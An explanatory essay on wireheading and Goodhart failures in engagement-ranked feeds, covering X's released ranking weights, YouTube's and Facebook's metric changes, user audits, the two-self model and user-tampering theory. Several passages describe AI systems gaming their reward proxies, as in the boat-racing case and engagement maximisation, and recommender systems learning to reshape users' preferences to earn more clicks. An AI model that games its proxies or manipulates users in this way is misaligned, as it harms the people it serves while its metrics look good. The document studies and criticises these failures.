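# Wireheading and degenerate optimisation in feeds tuned to user feedback

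## Personalised feeds and the meaning of wireheading

A personalised feed is a stream of items that software chooses or generates for one person and adjusts according to that person's responses. The home pages of Facebook, YouTube and X work this way, as do most short-video apps. The software records behaviour such as clicks, likes, time spent watching and return visits, but it cannot observe whether an item did the person any good. Engineers call the recorded behaviour engagement, and commonly tune feeds to increase it.

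Engagement and benefit often go together, but not always, so a system that keeps getting better at raising engagement may serve its users worse. Writers on AI safety call one form of this failure wireheading, a word that goes back to experiments in which rats sent electric current into their own brains. Degenerate optimisation is a looser name for the result, in which a system scores well by settling on narrow or extreme output that nobody would have picked.

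### One cycle of a feed

Most large feeds share a basic design. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, describes it for short videos. The system gathers candidate videos, and a lightweight model narrows them to between 10 and 100. Other models predict how the viewer will respond to each video, and the system turns these predictions into a score and sorts the videos by it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes much the same sequence across the industry, ending with a re-ranking step that adjusts properties of the whole feed, such as its variety.

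X published the working code and weights of its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of that code, traces one request through the system. The system first collects a few thousand posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from strangers. A model named Phoenix then makes about sixty predictions for each post, including the chance that this viewer will like it, reply to it or report it, and how many seconds they will spend on it. The ranking code multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The system selects 50 posts but shows only 35, keeping the extras to replace any that later visibility checks remove.

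*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, lists the weights. A like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. Pressing "not interested" counts −43.2 and reporting the post −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of likes or reports the post has collected. X's developers added a note to the code to correct readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score.

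A score with only three of these terms shows how the arithmetic works:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 5 × P(reply) − 43.2 × P("not interested")

Suppose the system is choosing between a neighbour's guide to pruning an apple tree and a stranger's demand that the council fine anyone who keeps a dog in a flat. The example below uses X's weights and invented probabilities.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P("not interested") | Score |
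|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple tree | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.050 + 0.050 − 0.0432 = 0.0568 |
| Dogs in flats | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.010 + 0.300 − 0.1728 = 0.1372 |

The post about dogs scores more than twice as high as the one about the apple tree, although this viewer is five times less likely to like it and four times more likely to reject it. Almost all of its score comes from the reply term, which is the same for a furious reply as for a grateful one. If the dog post's predicted chance of "not interested" rose from 0.4% to about 0.6%, the negative term would be large enough to put the apple tree post first.

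People set these weights and keep changing them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, written about an earlier release, warned that platforms often adjust their formulas. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the latest code, reports that by early December 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had changed to −55.72. With those values, and the reply weight left at 5, the dog post's lead shrinks from 0.080 to 0.026.

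X also adjusts the sum before showing any posts. It cuts the score of posts from unfollowed accounts by a quarter, lowers the score of each additional post by the same author, and reorders the list to spread out similar posts. The system then logs what the viewer does while scrolling. The log affects the next request almost at once, because Phoenix combines a lasting numerical profile of each user with that user's recent actions. Over a longer period, engineers retrain the prediction models on the accumulated logs, and the cycle starts again. The logs contain responses only to posts that the feed displayed. If the apple-tree post ranked too low to appear, the next model has no data on how this viewer would have responded to it.

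### Engagement, enjoyment and considered judgement

A woman opens a video app at eleven at night, meaning to stay five minutes. She watches prank clips for most of an hour and laughs at many of them. She types two angry replies under a clip about cyclists. She sits through a dull four-minute video on how to bleed a radiator. The next morning she says the radiator video was the only thing worth seeing and she wishes she had gone to sleep.

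Her engagement is what the log records, which is an hour of watch time, two replies and one instructional video watched to the end. Her enjoyment is how pleasant each item was while she was using it, and she enjoyed the pranks a lot and the cyclists not at all. Her considered judgement is what she says on reflection was worth seeing, and it favours the radiator video. That judgement can also be wrong, because she may be undervaluing an evening's laughter or answering as the person she would like to be.

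Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, draw the same distinction with similar cases: a person may reply out of anger, click to find out what an item is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. They still treat engagement as evidence of value. An explicit like is stronger evidence than a click, but it is difficult to work out how much stronger. Companies tend to leave out this step when they describe their feeds. Meta says that Reels ranks videos higher if they will "provide more value for you", yet every prediction it lists is about behaviour, such as finishing a video, liking it, hiding it or going on to the next. Changing the signals does not necessarily change that. In October 2026, Elon Musk said that X was building models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again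 To Focus on Read Time* (2026), but this is a move from some kinds of engagement to others.

There is field evidence that the gap is real. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users on a standard scale of 19 personal values, from humility to hedonism. They then scored the posts in each person's "Following" feed, drawn from accounts the person had chosen, and in the algorithmic "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values. This measures considered judgement only indirectly, because it compares posts with general values and not with the user's verdict on each post, and a person may well think an opponent's argument worth reading. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the feed simply gives people what they care about.

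### The electrode experiments

In 1953 the psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot in an open enclosure where it had received a pulse of current through an electrode in its brain. The review *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that the experimenters quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, which it worked energetically to do. X-rays suggested that the electrode's tip was in or near the septal area, a region deep in the front of the brain. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner published a rate of 1,920 responses an hour, about one every two seconds, according to The Next Web's history of the subject, *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021). A second review, *Dopamine and Beyond*, notes that rats will pursue such stimulation over food and water.

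The story has become more dramatic as people have retold it. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, says some of the rats kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the researchers disconnected the animals after 24 hours to save them from starving. According to The Next Web's history, no rats died in the original experiments, and the evidence for self-starvation comes from a separate study in 1971. The word "wirehead" came after the original experiments, from Larry Niven's 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy".

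Olds and others announced that they had found the brain's pleasure centres. Neuroscientists have since distinguished wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* attributes liking to a small and fragile brain circuit and wanting to a larger, more robust system that runs on dopamine. Stimulating only the wanting system could produce craving without pleasure, and the count of lever presses, which corresponds to engagement in a feed, would look the same either way. The human evidence is unclear. In the 1960s the neuroscientist Robert Heath let patients with implanted electrodes stimulate themselves, and they reported both extreme pleasure and an overwhelming compulsion to continue. Those experiments were questionable in both ethics and method, so it is safest to say only that stimulation may produce wanting without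 liking.

### Two senses of wireheading

The term "wireheading" moved into computing through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. After each action, the program receives a number as its reward and adjusts itself to repeat high-scoring actions more often. The designer intends the reward to track something good, and wireheading means raising the reward directly without achieving that good.

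In one sense of wireheading, a machine corrupts its own reward. AISafety.info describes a counter inside an agent's head that records how well things are going; the agent is wireheaded if something reaches in and turns the counter up. A feed that wireheaded itself this way would add clicks to its own log that no user had made. Some writers use the term more broadly. The Next Web applies it to a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and circled endlessly to collect bonus items instead of finishing the course. In that case the counter worked properly, but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to count, which many researchers prefer to call specification gaming.

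In the other sense, the machine stimulates a person, because that person's response is its reward. In the usual thought experiment, a powerful AI has the goal of making humans happy and pumps them full of heroin. GreaterWrong's encyclopedia entry *Wireheading* calls the result "counterfeit utility", a good feeling without the things people value. It also cites the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that pleasure is the brain's measure of how well things are going, and that a badly designed machine would change this measure with chemicals because that is much easier than making things go well.

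Feeds mostly raise this second problem, and from here on "wireheading" refers to it. The user is, in effect, part of the measuring instrument. Every click in the log really happened, so an audit would find no false entries, but the user did not get the benefit that the clicks were supposed to indicate.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. The general rule about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four ways this happens, and feeds offer an example of each. In regressional failure, the proxy equals the goal plus error, so picking the highest scores also picks large errors. In extremal failure, the proxy tracks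 the goal in the ordinary range but not outside it. Ten extra minutes of viewing may mean a better evening, but five extra hours probably do not. In causal failure, raising the proxy leaves the goal unchanged. People who like an app open it daily, but pestering people with notifications until they do the same will not make them like it. In adversarial failure, other people exploit the proxy, such as creators who learn what scores well and supply it.

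How harmful the regressional kind is depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simple model M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. If G and ξ are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero and equal spread, an item that scores M = 4 has an expected true value of 2, and an item that scores 2 has an expected value of 1. The measure overstates the value of both, but choosing the higher-scoring item is still right on average. If ξ instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than G, enormous errors are more common than enormous merits. M and G then become negatively correlated among the very top scores, and maximising the measure harms the goal. The paper calls this the strong form of the law. The difference matters for feeds because they show people the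 top of a list of thousands. Whether the errors on any real feed have such thick tails is an empirical question.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the effect to be robust across a wide range of test environments. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) presents social media ranking as a case in which AI systems have already gamed their proxies. There is less evidence on the harm this does. In an essay urging work on the problem, Vendrov and Nixon argued that popular feeds optimise metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about" and blamed the feeds for addiction and political radicalisation. In October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative".

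### Horizon and equilibrium

The horizon is how far into the future a system counts rewards when it chooses an item. Suppose one clip earns ten minutes of viewing tonight but leaves the viewer too fed up to return tomorrow, while another earns seven minutes tonight and seven tomorrow. A myopic system, which counts only the response to the next item, picks the first, while a system with a two-day horizon picks the second because it earns fourteen minutes in total. The three-term score worked out above is myopic. Some of Meta's predictions cover a slightly longer period, such as the chance that a person who opens one reel will keep watching others. A longer horizon creates a different danger, user tampering, in which the system changes people's tastes or opinions because the change earns more engagement later.

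Both kinds of system act on an audience that changes in response. The viewer who answers the post about dogs gets more posts like it, and may come to expect quarrels and reply more readily. Writers notice which posts spread and write more like them. The next round of training data then contains more quarrels and less about apple trees, and the retrained model is accurate about users and posts that the previous model helped to shape. A degenerate equilibrium is a state in which feed, user and content keep reinforcing one another in this way at a narrow or extreme point. This can happen without anyone intending it or acting unreasonably.

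### Where the analogy fails

Applied to a feed, "wireheading" is an analogy. The electrode delivered current directly to brain tissue, whereas a person has to see and understand a post, and may find it boring. The experimenters could also repeat the same pulse, while a feed has to keep finding new items that users respond to from what other people have made. *The AI Risk Spectrum* asserts that social media algorithms "exploit these same reward mechanisms", but experiments with implanted electrodes cannot establish that about scrolling.

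The user can also close the app, delete it, or press "not interested". Pressing the button can raise the model's later estimates of how likely she is to reject similar posts, which the formula weights heavily against them, though the press itself deducts nothing from a post's score. These options limit how badly a feed can treat people, but less than they first appear to. Habit may keep someone scrolling through a feed she would not defend, and a score that counts only tonight's replies is unaffected if she leaves next month.

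## Choosing what to measure: clicks, watch time and enjoyment

The first choice in building a feed is which proxy to use. A company may want to keep people entertained, but according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a 2025 review, that goal is too broad to help decide which post to show one user at a given moment.

A proxy such as clicks or minutes watched can produce wireheading even if the system does no planning. The software only has to try different mixes of content and keep whichever raises the count. Using the count this way assumes that what people do shows what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference.

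### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host has to decide whether to refill the bowl, but the guest may love chips or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl somewhere else. They turn this situation into a mathematical model of a feed. The company in the model wants only to make its users better off but can observe only how long they stay, so any harm comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed.

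In the model, a person scrolls through items one at a time, and an impulsive self and a reflective self share control. The item on the screen catches the impulsive self with probability p, and the person then moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content.

The reflective self gains an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item there is a probability q that it wants another, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items in a session. Kleinberg and colleagues call q the span of the content. Every item also takes time the person could have spent on something else, and W is the value of that alternative. Once the reflective self has had enough, each further item gives it nothing, and the person still loses W.

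A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and yields v − W on each. When it ends, the impulsive self carries the person on to one unwanted item with probability p, to another with probability p², and so on. The sum p + p² + p³ + … equals p/(1 − p). Adding the two parts gives:

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

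The company can count the items seen, but it cannot observe the net benefit.

In a simplified example, the user wants exactly ten items. Each of the ten is worth 1, later items are worth nothing, and every item takes time worth 0.5. The wanted items bring a net benefit of 5. If p is 0.5, impulse adds one item on average, so the user sees 11 items and ends up 4.5 ahead. If p is 0.95, impulse adds 19 items, so the user sees 29 and ends up 4.5 behind. A company that judged the two feeds by session length would rate the harmful one more than two and a half times as highly as the other.

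The damage grows faster as p rises. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.55 adds about 0.2 unwanted items to the average session, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds ten.

### When longer sessions are better ones

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. Suppose the company starts with the p = 0.5 feed and tries two changes. One brings in better material, so the user's interest lasts for 12 items instead of 10. The other keeps the quality the same and raises p to 0.75.

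| Feed | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Items seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4.5 |
| Better material | 12 | 1 | 13 | 5.5 |
| More moreish material | 10 | 3 | 13 | 3.5 |

An A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of a system, would show the same gain of two items for both changes. If the company measures only session length, a larger test would not help distinguish them, because it would just estimate that gain more precisely.

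A ranking system can make the harmful change just by altering the mix of content it shows. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a random mixture of two kinds of content behaves like a single kind with the weighted average of their parameters. Suppose how-to videos have p = 0.2 and prank clips have p = 0.9, with the same value and span. An even mixture has p = 0.55 and adds 1.2 unwanted items to a session. A feed with 80% pranks has p = 0.76 and adds 3.2. The only feedback the system gets from raising the share of pranks is that people stay longer.

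Moreish material can be good for the user, because clips that appeal to the impulsive self may also be better. Suppose the value of each wanted item in the simplified example rises with moreishness, from 1 when p is 0 to 1.1 when p is 0.5. The user's net benefit then rises from 5 to 5.5, and sessions get longer. If value keeps rising at the same rate, the user's net benefit is highest at p = 0.5. A company that maximises session length will raise p to about 0.93, where the user sees nearly 24 items and gets no net benefit.

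Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging mix differs from the most beneficial one, the engaging mix must be more moreish, or hold the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item, or both. The second can happen without any impulsiveness. Someone with a cold radiator needs one clear video on how to bleed it. If the video is worth 3 to the viewer and takes up time worth 0.5, the net benefit is 2.5. If the feed instead supplies four muddled videos that together convey the same information, the viewer still gets 3 but gives up time worth 2, so the net benefit falls to 1, while the company records four times the engagement.

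Kleinberg and colleagues also find that maximising engagement is nearly harmless when no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. In the simplified example, if p never exceeded 0.1 and every mix had the same value per item, the user would lose at most 0.11 out of a possible benefit of about 5 when the feed maximised session length. If the average value per item could vary by 0.05 in either direction, the limit on the loss would rise to about 1.1, because a small loss on each item adds up over a session. The harm therefore depends on the content available to the feed, and they expect it to differ between, say, celebrity gossip and science videos.

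All of this is theory, and the model leaves out habits that form over months because it holds users fixed. It also assumes that items are independent of one another. Kleinberg and colleagues checked a version in which interest fades gradually instead of ending at a random moment, and the modelled users behaved much the same way. The basic conflict is also familiar to people who use feeds. Participants in Mozilla research described watching YouTube videos they did not want the site to recommend again, including "guilty pleasures" and clickbait.

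### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube has changed its main signal more than once, and has explained why. When Cristos Goodrow took over its search and recommendation system in early 2011, the team was using machine learning to maximise clicks. According to Business Insider, views rose sharply, but people often hopped quickly from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. YouTube's 2021 post *On YouTube's recommendation system* gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a video that appears from its title and thumbnail to show the match, but finds a person in a bedroom talking about it. The fan then tries another video with the same result, and a system that maximises clicks counts both as successes.

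In March 2012 YouTube began choosing suggested videos by watch time, and it extended the change to search later that year, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*. Views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube considered the change an improvement for users and explained why in its August 2012 post *Why We Focus on Watch Time*: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". This is the revealed-preference assumption. In the same post, YouTube told creators not to bother making videos shorter or longer to suit the system, because it was optimising how much each video contributed to a longer viewing session.

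Session length is also what the company in the two-self model maximises. Watch time did deal with the bedroom commentators, since a viewer who leaves after five seconds adds little to the total. But it cannot separate the ten wanted items from the nineteen unwanted ones. Critics inside and outside the company objected to the focus on watch time, Fortune (2019) reported. YouTube eventually made much the same point itself. Its 2021 post concedes that "not all watchtime is equal" and describes staying up late with random videos when one could have been learning a language. (Goodrow is among the people whom Kleinberg and colleagues thank for comments on their model.)

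YouTube responded by adding signals. A spokeswoman told Fortune that the recommendation system had changed in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which YouTube gauged from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it was also planning to measure "quality watch time", but had not yet decided how this would work. A later section covers the difficulties of ranking by survey answers. In 2025 Search Engine Journal still described the older signals, click-through rate and watch time, as important to YouTube's recommendations.

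Other companies continue to treat time spent as a sign of progress. In July 2026 Meta said that Instagram's latest AI recommendation systems had become better at predicting what people would watch next, and that this had led people to spend more time scrolling (Mehrotra, 2026, *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit*). People would spend more time on Instagram if it showed them better videos, but also if it showed them videos that were harder to stop watching. Better prediction is consistent with either explanation, because a model trained on what people watch learns to predict what they will watch, whatever their reason for watching it.

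### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook tried measuring conversation instead of time. It had already cut back on viral videos in the last months of 2017. In an earnings statement quoted by Nieman Lab, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company's changes had reduced time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. Inverse blamed the cut for Facebook's first loss of users in North America, while Nieman Lab suggested people might already have been gradually leaving.

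In January 2018 Mosseri, the head of Facebook's News Feed, announced a larger change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). The ranking would favour posts from friends and family, and posts likely to start a back-and-forth discussion in the comments, such as a friend asking for advice. Facebook also promised to keep demoting "engagement-bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but argued that the time people did spend would be more valuable (Fortune, 2018).

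To put this into practice, engineers had to assign points to each kind of interaction. CNN, citing an internal note of 21 December 2017, reports that Facebook built the first version in just over a month. According to Wall Street Journal figures reproduced in *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the people knew each other. Emoji reactions had counted five times as much as likes since 2017, and Merril and Oremus (2021) point out in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that this included the angry face.

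Facebook staff warned that the platform was becoming an angrier place. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were reorienting their posts towards outrage because it drew comments and reactions, according to internal documents reviewed by The Wall Street Journal (2021). One team of data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", such as politics and news. Facebook disputed some of this. A spokeswoman told CNN that the change was not a "sea change", since the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She also said the company had drawn on research and tested several versions before the launch.

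The memos are good evidence of what Facebook's researchers concluded from data that outsiders lacked. They are still weaker evidence than an experiment, and political argument may have been growing angrier for other reasons. The episode does show that a metric chosen with good intentions can still reward the wrong behaviour. Facebook announced in advance that it was willing to accept a fall in time spent, and by its own account it had already given up a good deal of it. It then chose another count of behaviour, which quarrels raised as readily as conversations did.

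### Auditing Twitter's ranking

An outside study of Twitter, now X, came closer to measuring the gap between what engagement ranking selects and what users say they want. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed and mixed the two sets in random order. For each tweet, they asked which emotions its author was expressing, which emotions the participant felt, and whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it.

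The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers varied across the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Users liked the ranked selection slightly better than the chronological one across all tweets, but liked it less for political tweets. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the other political side (+0.24), and reading them left people feeling worse about that side (−0.17). Experiments inside Twitter had already found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the service, yet it also chose political tweets that they were less inclined to ask for.

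Milli and colleagues predicted that the ranked tweets would make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test their rankings for retention and that people in a good mood come back. Readers did report more happiness (+0.12), but they also reported more of the other three emotions in the survey, including anger. A designer who had measured only happiness would have concluded that the ranking was doing well.

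The audit has several limitations. Participants answered questions about every tweet, whereas people normally skip many as they scroll. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological timeline is an imperfect baseline because the ranking influences whom people follow over the years. The study measured feelings at a single moment, so it cannot show whether they lasted.

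*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain which signals are at fault. The study, mentioned in the previous section, compared 715 users' feeds with their personal values, using data from September and October 2024. Users tended to follow accounts whose posts matched their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among posts from those accounts, the correlation between users' values and what the algorithm promoted was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

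Epstein and colleagues also found that users mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies had little correlation with users' values, averaging −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the sample, but code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. That weighting could explain why the algorithm promotes posts at odds with users' values. Only 149 participants supplied usable engagement records, and the researchers say this explanation still needs a direct test. If it is right, a designer could bring the feed closer to users' values without surveys by giving likes more weight and replies less.

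### The case for trusting behaviour

Defenders of engagement can argue that choices are better evidence than survey answers, because people say they want documentaries and then watch something else. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economists often give choices more weight because answers may fail to predict behaviour or may reflect what respondents think a researcher wants to hear. Defenders can add that people choose freely whether to open an app, whom to follow and which clip to finish, and that they know more about their own evenings than an engineer does. On this view, users will leave a feed that wastes their time for one that doesn't.

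The companies' records partly support this. YouTube accepted a 20% fall in views to get rid of misleading videos. When it demoted salacious and tabloid material, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with leaving the material alone, so in that case the content the company thought worse was also less engaging. Twitter's users slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall. Later studies that Milli and colleagues cite also cast doubt on the popular idea that YouTube's recommendations lead people step by step to extremist channels, finding that viewers often arrive through subscriptions and links from other sites.

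Users can leave in the two-self model, so it can be used to test the claim that poor feeds lose users. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self can predict the average outcome of a visit and stays away if it expects to be worse off. In the simplified example, the user breaks even when impulse adds ten unwanted items, which happens at p = 10/11, or about 0.91. At p = 0.95 a visit would run to 29 items, so the user never opens the app. If a company kept raising p, sessions would lengthen from 11 items to 20 and then drop to zero, as the user goes "cold turkey".

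The threat of leaving protects people too little to fully support the defence. It stops the feed from making a foresighted user worse off than staying away would, but it lets the feed use up the entire benefit of 5 that the good items provide. The longest session the company can get is the 20-item one, in which the user gains nothing, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the same holds whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies. If a rival app offered the same ten good items with p at 0.5, the user could have 4.5 by switching, and the first company would have to improve. The defence is therefore stronger where people can move easily between similar services than where their friends and favourite creators are all in one place.

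A company can also fail to notice that users have left. Suppose three people use the original feed, two who value their time at 0.5 per item and a busier one who values it at 0.6. At p = 0.5, each watches 11 items and benefits overall. If the company raises p to 0.9, the busier user would lose 1.4 per visit, so they leave. The other two stay and watch 19 items each, although their net benefit falls from 4.5 to 0.5. All three users are worse off, yet the average session is longer and total viewing rises from 33 items to 38. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies track how many people choose to visit as well as how long they stay. In this example, the drop from three visitors to two would have warned the company.

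All of this assumes that people predict their own behaviour well. A user who expects p to be 0.5 when it is actually 0.95 will lose 4.5 per visit until experience corrects the forecast, and experiments on habit and self-control, discussed later, suggest that this can be slow. People also do not always decide to visit. A clip sent by a friend can start a session before the reflective self has considered whether to visit.

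Another part of the defence is that people choose what to watch once they are inside the app. Kleinberg and colleagues extended their model to a page that offers several videos. If each thumbnail has a one in five chance of tempting the impulsive self, a page with five thumbnails tempts it 67% of the time and a page with ten tempts it 89% of the time. A longer menu also gives the reflective self better options, so more choice can help. But in most of the cases they computed, the menu that maximised engagement was longer than the one that was best for the user.

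A determined user might instead train the feed by refusing tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models this with a reflective self that decides whether to open an item and an impulsive self that decides how long to stay. Suppose a tempting item holds the user for 20 minutes and a more rewarding one for 5. The system will recommend the tempting kind unless the user opens it less than a quarter of the time. Each refusal forgoes the item's small reward, so refusing is worthwhile only for someone who cares enough about later recommendations. Shirali proves that users can steer the system if they look further ahead than a certain threshold, and otherwise end up with a feed that serves the system's objective. Even a small deliberate signal, such as an additional click to show lack of interest, can lower the threshold considerably.

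The model cannot establish whether the reflective self's judgement should be final. It counts the pleasure of an unwanted item as zero, which is a value judgement. Suppose each of the nineteen extra clips gives the viewer 0.6 of real enjoyment, a little more than the 0.5 she loses in time. The 29-item session then leaves her 6.9 ahead instead of 4.5 behind. The woman who laughed at prank clips until midnight and regretted it in the morning could have gained or lost overall, and her viewing log would look the same either way.

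## Choosing how far ahead the system plans

The two-self model in the previous section assumed that a person's tastes were fixed, so a feed could waste her evening but not change what she liked. In reality, tastes change, partly because of what people watch and read, and a system that counts future responses may get more reward by changing them.

Engineers usually set the horizon with a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1. A click t steps from now counts as γ^t of a click now. At γ = 0 the system is myopic. At γ = 0.5 a click ten steps away is worth about a thousandth of an immediate one, and at γ = 0.999 it is worth 99% of one.

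### Why a predictable user is worth more

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known argument that a long horizon is dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that algorithms for choosing social media content, in pursuit of a long-term objective, learn to make people's clicks more predictable rather than simply adjusting to what people like. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible*, quoted in the forum discussion *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, he writes that the way to get more clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so such an algorithm could push people towards extremes without anyone intending it.

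Suppose a woman wants gardening videos on half of her evenings and cycling videos on the other half, and clicks only on the kind she wants that evening. The feed cannot predict which kind that will be, so its top suggestion is right half the time. If months of gardening videos ended her interest in cycling, the top suggestion would be right every evening. She would be no keener on videos than before, but the feed would record twice as many clicks on its top suggestion.

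The argument holds only if what people see changes their tastes, some tastes are easier to serve than others, and the training process can learn the connection. The system must also count later clicks, which a myopic system does not.

### Recommendation as a causal diagram

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, formalised this worry by modelling recommendation in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the system's record of recent recommendations and responses, such as the number of clicks on each topic over the past hour, six hours and day. An action is a choice of one or more items to show. The reward is based on user behaviour, for example 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action.

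Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system holds identical records for them, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The model therefore needs a further variable, θ, for each person's hidden interests and opinions.

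They then draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what can affect what. An item can lead to reward along two kinds of path:

item → recorded response → reward

item → changed preferences → later recorded response → later reward

The designer wants the system to earn reward along the path through the recorded response alone, by finding something the user already likes. The path through changed preferences exists because reading can alter a person's interests, which affects later clicks. A myopic system gets no credit for effects along this path, but with a longer horizon, the later reward counts in favour of whichever item changed the user's interests.

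An arrow in such a diagram shows that an influence is possible, but not how strong it is. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately leave open how reading changes people. They do show that the path remains when the proxy changes. A system that rewards time spent on an article as well as clicks has the same problem, because a person's interests affect how long they read.

### Learnable and exploited tampering

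Kasirzadeh and Evans define two stages of user tampering, using the idea of an instrumental goal. A system has an instrumental goal to influence something if it can influence it and doing so would increase the system's expected reward. This does not require the software to have desires or awareness.

User tampering is *learnable* for a system that has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden preferences at one or more points in time. Tampering is then possible but not guaranteed, because the system might never discover the opportunity during training or might learn another way to earn reward.

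A system *exploits* user tampering if its behaviour depends on the opportunity to tamper. The definition compares the system with a hypothetical system that had the same training in a world where recommendations cannot change preferences. If the two would recommend different items in at least one state, the real system exploits user tampering.

This definition covers many recommendations that nobody would object to. Suppose a video app shows beginner guitar lessons to people who do not play, because those who watch three lessons often go on to watch guitar videos for months. Training would not have favoured the lessons if they could not create an interest in the guitar, so the app meets the definition, even though many of its users would be grateful. A system that avoided an item because it might put someone off a favourite subject would also meet it. The definition identifies recommendations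 that depend on changing people, but deciding which changes are bad requires a separate judgement.

### Why fixes for reward tampering do not carry over

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a system that changes its user has tampered with the transition function rather than the reward function. The user's response determines the reward, but in their model the reward function is the rule that a click is worth 1, and that rule stays the same throughout. The user is part of the environment, and changing the user changes the probability that a given item will produce a click. Researchers had already proposed several remedies for reward tampering, and some had suggested that social manipulation might be a form of it.

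Suppose a household robot learns from its owner's comments what counts as a tidy room, and it can influence its own estimate so that a messy room scores well. The owner's real standard has not changed, and a good remedy keeps the robot's estimate tied to it. With a feed, by contrast, the user's standard itself changes. A user who now clicks on angrier articles really does prefer them, at least when she clicks.

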